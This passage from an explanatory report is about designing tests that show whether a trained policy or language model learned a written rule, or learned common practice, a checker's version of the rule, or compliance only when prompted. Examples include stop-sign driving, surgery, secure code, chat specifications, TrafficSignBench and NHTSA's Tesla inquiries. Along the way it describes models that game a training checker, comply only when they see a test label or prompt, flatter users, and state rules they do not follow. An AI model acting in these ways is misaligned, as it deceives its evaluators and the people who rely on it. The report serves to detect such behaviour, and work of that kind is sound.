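Frequent corrections are a warning sign, but they don't prove that the policy needs retraining. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) argues that an unsafe policy can trigger so many large corrections that the system drifts far from the intended behaviour. In Römer and colleagues' experiments, however, policies that broke the limit 56% of the time without the filter completed about as many tasks with it on. Those corrections only slowed the arm down. An engineer should therefore compare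 how often the system completes its task with and without the limit enforced, and retrain the policy if the difference is large.

The limit can also help retrain the policy. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* trains the policy towards the nearest permitted action, in effect relabelling the data with the filter as the expert. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025) disturbs the system while the expert demonstrates, so that the recordings include recoveries from near-dangerous situations. A policy trained by trial and error with the filter on may not learn the rule. In *CBF-RL* (2025), a simulated robot trained that way did well with the filter and much worse without it. Training with both the filter and a safety term in the reward produced a policy that still reached its goal without the filter.

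A policy has to be retrained when the rule requires a skill it lacks. A pause can stop a robot from cutting before the critical view is complete, but to complete the view, the robot must clear the fat and fibrous tissue that hide the ducts. A robot trained only on gallbladders that someone else had dissected would wait until a surgeon took over. It needs demonstrations of the dissection from surgeons who did it properly.

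## Testing which standard the model learned

A retrained car that passes a test at every stop sign may have learned the written standard, but other explanations fit the same result. It may have learned to do what most drivers do, and the test may have included only busy junctions, where most drivers stop. It may have learned the training checker's version of the rule. If that checker counts half a second below 0.5 metres per second as a stop, the car can pass by creeping over the line at 1 mph. Or the car may comply only when given the "pass" label from training, which the test software supplies and the software on the road won't.

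### Cases that separate the explanations

A discriminating case is a situation in which two explanations predict different actions. To build one, the tester writes down what the car would do under each explanation and keeps the situation only if the answers differ. For the stop sign, the predictions look like this:

| What the car learned | Cross traffic, label on | Empty junction, label on | Empty junction, label off |
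|---|---|---|---|
| Written standard | Stands still | Stands still | Stands still |
| Common practice | Stands still | Rolls at about 4 mph | Rolls at about 4 mph |
| Checker's version | Stands still | Creeps at 1 mph | Creeps at 1 mph |
| Compliance only when prompted | Stands still | Stands still | Rolls at about 4 mph |

Testing the car in cross traffic doesn't help distinguish the explanations, because the car has to wait for the other vehicle whatever it has learned. The two tests at empty junctions distinguish all the explanations from one another, but only if the tester measures speed more finely than the training checker did.

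The other fields need different test cases. Each cell below describes a situation where a model that learned the written standard would act differently from one that learned the alternative at the top of the column.

| Field | Common practice | Checker's version | Compliance only when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | The duct and artery look obvious, but the lower gallbladder is still attached to the liver | The view looks complete from the front, but a third structure is visible from behind | The same operation without a reminder to confirm the anatomy |
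| Coding | A quick internal tool, where a programmer might paste a user's text straight into a database query | A flaw spread over two files, which the training scanner misses and an attack exposes | The same request without the word "secure" |
| Chat | A question whose best answer is one sentence, when raters prefer long answers | A question with a certain answer, when the rubric rewards expressing uncertainty | The same question without the specification in the prompt |

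In the first surgical case, a robot that follows the written standard keeps dissecting, while one that follows common practice might start clipping, since surgeons in the Sichuan video competition fully met the requirement to free the lower gallbladder in only 16% of operations. For the chat rubric, the tester could ask whether 91 is a prime number. It is not, because 91 is 7 × 13, so a model that hedges has followed the rubric but given the user a worse answer.

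A test also needs situations in which the rule doesn't apply. A car that stops at every junction would pass every stop-sign case, and only a junction where it has priority would reveal the fault. Several reviewers should agree before the test on what the written standard requires in each case, because a case they can't agree on tests the wording of the rule more than the model.

### How much evidence each result provides

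The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over another:

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{written standard})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{common practice})}.$$

Suppose a car that learned the written standard makes occasional errors but still comes to a full stop 98% of the time, with or without cross traffic. A car that learned common practice stops as often as the invented fleet does, at 10% of empty junctions and 75% of those with cross traffic.

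| | Empty junction | Cross traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of one full stop | 0.98/0.10 = 9.8 | 0.98/0.75 = 1.31 |
| Consecutive full stops for 1,000 to 1 | 4 | 26 |
| Effect of one departure | Divides the evidence by 45 | Divides the evidence by 12.5 |

Likelihood ratios from independent results multiply, so three full stops at empty junctions give 9.8³ = 941 to 1, just short of 1,000 to 1, and a fourth raises the ratio to about 9,200 to 1. At junctions with cross traffic, the tester needs 26 full stops to reach 1,000 to 1. If the model rolled through an empty junction after the four full stops, the ratio would fall to about 205 to 1, and one more full stop at an empty junction would raise it to about 2,000 to 1.

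The tester multiplies the starting odds by these ratios. If the developer had cloned the raw recordings, the tester might start at 100 to 1 against the written standard, and four full stops would bring the odds to about 92 to 1 in favour. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the results are independent, but four approaches to the same junction on the same afternoon may provide little more evidence than one.

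If two explanations predict the same test result, the likelihood ratio is 1, and repeating the test will not distinguish them. For example, a tester who scores 10,000 stops with the training checker cannot tell whether the car satisfies the rule or only the checker.

Four stops are enough to reject common practice, but they don't show that the car is reliable. A car that stops at half of all empty junctions would pass four in a row about 6% of the time. To limit the rate of departures, the tester needs a longer run. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no departures in n independent opportunities is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives

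$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, a tester who sees no departures in 300 opportunities can put the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. A single departure raises that limit to about 1.6%. A car that stops 98% of the time would average six departures in 300 opportunities and have a 0.2% chance of making none. The developer therefore has to choose a tolerable rate before deciding how large the test should be. A limit of 0.1% takes 3,000 opportunities with no departures.

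The limit holds only for the mix of situations in the test. If 290 of the 300 junctions had cross traffic, only ten would be empty, and the upper limit on the rate of rolling at empty junctions would be about 26%.

### Running the test

Evaluators should report results separately for each rule and each kind of situation, with the number of opportunities beside each rate. An overall score can hide a complete failure, as it did in the Surrey study, where the imitation-only policy broke one rule every time.

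The checker should use a different method from the one used in training. If training used a scanner that reads code, the test should attack the running program. Two of the four Secure-Instruct models improved according to the scanner that had helped choose their training examples, but not when tests ran their code. If the checker flags only a share Sp of real departures, a clean run of n opportunities limits the departure rate to about 3/(n × Sp). CodeQL missed about two thirds of the insecure answers in the experiment by Firouzi and Ghafari. At that error rate, a clean report on 300 programs would limit the rate of insecure code to about 3% instead of 1%. Checkers can also raise false alarms. One that wrongly flags 1% of compliant actions will raise about three alarms in 300 opportunities even if the model is perfect, so a person has to look at every alarm.

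The tester should keep whole junctions, hospitals or code projects out of training and use them for the test. Holding back random clips isn't enough, because two clips of the same junction test nearly the same thing. Holding back whole rules is a harder test, but it makes sense only for a model that receives rules in words. A driving policy can't learn what a particular sign means if that sign never appears in training.

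The most direct way to test whether a model follows a rule is to change the rule and keep the scene the same. Suppose the tester runs 100 scenes twice, once with a "no left turn" sign and once with a "no right turn" sign. A policy that always turns right obeys in 100 of the 200 runs but never obeys both signs in the same scene. A policy that picks left or right at random would obey both in about 25 scenes. At an empty junction, the tester can replace the stop sign with a yield sign, which lets the car continue without stopping. A car that stops for both signs has learned to stop at junctions, and one that rolls through both has learned to look for traffic.

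The same method works with rules stated in words. A tester can tell a coding model that a project passes all user input through one named function, then name a different function in a second run. Invented rules like these have an advantage over real ones because the model can't have learned them from common practice.

Finally, the tester should compare the rules a model states with the actions it takes. The model that Baines and colleagues trained on a shipping office's Charter could still recite rules it had stopped following. The tester should ask about the rule in a separate conversation, because the question can prompt the model to comply. If the developer used inoculation prompting, the test should also include requests that mention the unwanted behaviour, even to forbid it, because such wording can bring the behaviour back.

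### TrafficSignBench

*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, September 2026) is the largest test of this kind for driving. It includes automatic checkers for 34 traffic signs in a driving simulator and 29 types of scenario built around those signs. The test set has 5,800 scenes on real street layouts. The rules are Russian, but on average about 92% of the signs have equivalents in the other countries the researchers examined that follow the same international convention.

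Its scenes are designed to distinguish cars that follow the rule from cars that don't. Where a sign forbids a route, the forbidden route is the shorter way to the destination. In tests of giving way, the simulator releases a line of cars on the main road just as the tested car arrives. Smirnova and colleagues point out that in randomly generated scenes, conflicting traffic may never appear, or the speed limit may already match the car's usual speed.

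The main score counts a run only if the car obeys the sign and also reaches its destination, so a car can't succeed by standing still. These are some of the results:

| Driving policy | Reached destination | Obeyed the sign and reached destination |
|---|---|---|
| CaRL, trained by reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 2.9% |
| PlanT-2, trained by imitation | 56.1% | 5.9% |
| Best standard policy, a simple car-following program | 52% | 9.0% |
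| PlanT-2 after further training | 74.8% | 72.3% |
| CaRL with the rules imposed on it | 81.3% | 80.0% |

CaRL reached its destination more often than any other standard policy but had the lowest combined score. Ordinary measures of driving are therefore poor guides to compliance. Across nine policies, rank on the usual driving score had a slightly negative correlation (−0.20) with rank on the combined score. Collision rates were a much better guide overall, but they were almost unrelated to whether a car obeyed signs about routes.

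The standard policies failed because they had no explicit access to the rules, so their results of 2.9% to 9.0% aren't evidence that they copied bad habits. For the further training, Smirnova and colleagues gave PlanT-2 the signs as an input and about 29,000 demonstrations, all from driving programs with the rules imposed on them. Because they made both changes together, the rise from 5.9% to 72.3% doesn't show how much each contributed.

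In a second experiment, Smirnova and colleagues ran the retrained policy on 580 of the test scenes, then ran it again with the meaning of each sign hidden. The sign was still there as an obstacle, but the policy couldn't tell what kind of sign it was.

| Signs about | Compliance, sign known | Compliance, sign hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | 71.4% | 18.5% |
| Speed | 98.8% | 18.8% |
| Obstacles and reserved lanes | 89.4% | 11.9% |
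| Routes | 98.2% | 50.9% |
| All | 90.3% | 28.9% |

The policy was clearly using the signs, not just being more careful. The 50.9% for routes is about what it would get by guessing between a legal and an illegal road. Pedestrian crossings were the only exception, with 100% compliance whether the sign was visible or hidden, because the road markings and pedestrians were sufficient cues. Hiding a sign is a weaker test than swapping it, though. It shows that the policy needs the sign, but not that it would do the opposite if the sign's meaning were reversed.

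In the full test, the retrained policy broke the target rule in 198 of 5,800 runs (3.4%). In another 1,430, it obeyed the sign but didn't reach the destination. Compliance was therefore 96.6%, compared with 90.3% in the smaller experiment, a gap too large to be due to chance. The two figures may count unfinished runs differently, but the fall to 28.9% is far too large for that to change the conclusion.

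The 96.6% should be read with caution because Smirnova and colleagues kept a demonstration for training only if it passed the same checkers that later graded the policy. That figure therefore can't show whether the policy learned the written rule or the checkers' version of it. The test also used new street layouts but no new signs. Each type of scenario has 200 test runs, from 20 layouts with ten variations each. No violations in 200 independent runs would put an upper limit of 1.5% on the violation rate. If the ten variations on a layout always had the same outcome, there would be only 20 independent runs, and the limit would be 14%.

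Most scenes also test one rule at a time, so they can't show what the policy does when two rules conflict. The simulator gives the policy a correct description of every sign. That makes it easier to see whether the policy follows a rule when it has the correct information about a sign, but a real car has to read the sign first.

### Secure code and written specifications

For code, the nearest equivalent to the combined score is a benchmark that counts a program only if it works and survives attack. BaxBench and SusVibes, the two benchmarks in the *Beyond Passing Tests* review, can both be scored this way. SusVibes also tests whether agents write secure code only when prompted. Most of the agents' working solutions were insecure even with a hint about the vulnerability, which is evidence against the idea that a reminder is enough. Lack of skill and copied habit are more likely causes.

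Such benchmarks can show whether a model learned the written standard or common practice only if the two would lead to different code on their tasks. An insecure program departs from the standard, but a secure one may come from a task in which most programmers would have written secure code anyway. A tester could find the useful tasks by giving each one to a model trained only on ordinary repositories and keeping those for which it usually writes insecure code. Suppose that model writes secure code in 30% of the chosen tasks, and a model that had learned the standard would do so in 95%. Each secure program is then evidence that the tested model learned the standard, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.2, and six in a row give a combined ratio of about 1,000 to 1.

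For chat models, the tester must first split the specification into statements that an answer can either follow or violate. Each statement then needs requests in which following it changes the answer, and its own row in the results table. Before OpenAI released the April 2025 update that made its model flattering, such a table for its Model Spec would have had no results in the row for flattery.

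Small samples are a particular risk with long specifications. Testing a document of 100 statements with 20 requests for each takes 2,000 answers, but if the model followed a given statement in all 20 answers, it could still depart from that statement up to about 14% of the time.

The shipping-office experiment by Baines and colleagues comes closest to TrafficSignBench in design, because its tests made the Charter's choice of crew differ from the cheapest one. It also varied the burden of compliance, which would be useful in any test. As the burden increases within the range the rule allows, a model that has learned the rule should comply about as often as before, while one that weighs the rule against convenience should comply less often. For the car, the tester could lengthen the delay that a full stop causes.

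When a chat answer doesn't break the rule, graders should also record what the model did instead. A model may stop agreeing with false answers but still not correct them, as in the common-divisor test.

### What internal activity can add

Behaviour alone often doesn't show why a model failed. A car that rolls past a stop sign may have missed the sign, or it may have detected it and not stopped. Researchers can help distinguish these cases with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a fact, such as "there is a stop sign ahead", from the network's internal activity. If the probe detects the sign in most of the runs where the car rolled through, failed perception is a poor explanation for those runs.

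A positive probe result shows that the network contained information about the sign, but not that the policy used it. To test whether it did, researchers can alter the activity that represents the sign and see whether the car's action changes. This is the internal version of hiding the sign in TrafficSignBench. A negative result is harder to interpret because the probe may have tested for the wrong pattern.

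Probes are less useful for telling the standards apart. A car that learned the written rule and one that learned the checker's version both have to detect the sign, so a probe for the sign would give the same result for both. Finding a rule in the network also doesn't show that the model will follow it. Internal activity can still help researchers choose which tests to run first, such as the prompts most likely to bring back a fault in an inoculated model.

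### Why reports from the road can't settle it

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into traffic violations by Teslas using Full Self-Driving, covering about 2.9 million vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the summary that opened the case, lists 58 incidents, which involved 14 crashes and 23 injuries. The most common types were running a red light at a junction and entering an oncoming lane.

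The reports describe what the cars did, which could have several causes. NHTSA groups complaints that a car failed to stop fully or stay stopped at a red light with complaints that it failed to detect or display the light correctly. Some cars came to a complete stop and then drove on while the light was still red. A car might do that because it had learned to treat a red light like a stop sign, or because it had misread the light, perhaps by mistaking another lane's signal for its own. If both causes would produce the same complaint equally often, the complaint has a likelihood ratio of 1, and more complaints like it would not help distinguish the causes.

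Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since acted to fix the problem. This is only a little evidence, but a local cause, such as the position of the lights or a map error, seems more likely than a habit learned from drivers all over the country. Human practice is also a weaker explanation for red lights than for stop signs, because in the Colorado survey, violations at red lights were far rarer than failures to stop properly at stop signs.

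Complaints are also a biased sample, because people report cars that frighten them. If a car rolls through an empty junction at 4 mph, as its owner would have done, nobody is surprised and probably nobody complains. Field reports therefore tend to miss the habits that a model has copied most faithfully.

The records that could separate the causes are inside the car. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla that refers to 80 complaints and reports, asks for a timeline of each crash from 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla has to state which signals and signs the system perceived, whether it perceived them correctly, whether they conflicted with the map, and what the system planned to do. Answers to those questions would sort the incidents roughly like this:

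| The car's record before it crossed the line | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| It registered no sign, or the wrong colour of light | Failed perception |
| It registered the signal but had a conflicting map | Faulty map, or a poor choice between the two |
| It registered the signal and planned to stop | Faulty control of the car |
| It registered the signal and planned to cross | Learned behaviour |

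Even the last row wouldn't show where the behaviour came from. To find out, an engineer could replay the scene in a simulator with the signal correctly described, then vary the traffic. If the car crossed only when the junction was empty, copying the experts' practice would be a good explanation.

NHTSA also asked how many miles cars had driven with FSD engaged, which it could use to calculate incidents per mile. Calculating a compliance rate would require the number of red lights the cars encountered.

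Collecting the answers was slow. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) records that Tesla's keyword searches returned many items unrelated to traffic violations. In January, Tesla still had 8,313 records to review by hand, at about 300 a day. It expected to process only ten incidents a week for the detailed questions. In the latest step it appears to have published, dated 20 March 2026, NHTSA gave Tesla until 17 April to finish supplying the crash details. The inquiry was still a preliminary evaluation, the stage before an engineering analysis.

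Electrek reported that NHTSA had just moved a different FSD inquiry, into crashes in poor visibility, to that later stage. The evidence in that inquiry does point to perception. CleanTechnica's *NHTSA Elevates Tesla FSD Probe To Engineering Analysis* (2026) reports the agency's finding that, in a group of crashes revealed by Tesla's responses, the system lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. So perception may also have failed in the red-light cases.

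A fatal crash in Buena Vista, New Jersey, leaves the same uncertainty. A Tesla Model 3 ran a stop sign and killed an 82-year-old man. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reported that Tesla's data show driver assistance was on, but that isn't enough to tell whether the car detected the sign. Redactions in the federal crash records make such questions harder for outsiders to answer, a problem Hill and Parkinson (2026) also raise in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

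A road test in Belgium came closer to an answer, because the testers could see the car's screen. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026), a group that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists drove about 400 km with FSD in July. In 30 km/h zones around Brussels, the car averaged 44 km/h. The screen showed that the car had recognised the 30 km/h signs, but it often displayed the limit as 50 km/h.

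If the car was acting on the limit it displayed, 44 km/h was within that limit, and the fault lay somewhere between reading the sign and setting the limit. But the speed would also fit a car that had learned to copy human drivers. In a study released in September, Tesla said that cars using FSD match the speed of surrounding traffic. To tell which explanation was right, the testers would need stretches of road where the screen showed the correct limit and no other cars were nearby.

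The same doubt applies to a petition about Tesla's driverless taxis. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) says that the petitioner accuses the taxis of exceeding the speed limit in active school zones. The agency opened a file on 9 October 2026, covering an estimated 1,000 cars. The evidence consists of four incidents, none of them crashes, and links to three videos. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) calculates from the 120-day rule that NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to grant or deny the request.

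A school-zone limit often applies only at certain hours or while lights are flashing, so a car can read the sign correctly and still misjudge whether the limit is in force. It can also identify the limit correctly but match the speed of drivers who ignore it. A video that shows only the car's speed is consistent with both explanations. If NHTSA investigates, it should request records of the limit the car was using at that moment and the speed it had planned. The agency could then have Tesla's cars drive the same street with the school zone active and inactive, with and without other traffic, to see whether the zone's status or the traffic changes their speed.
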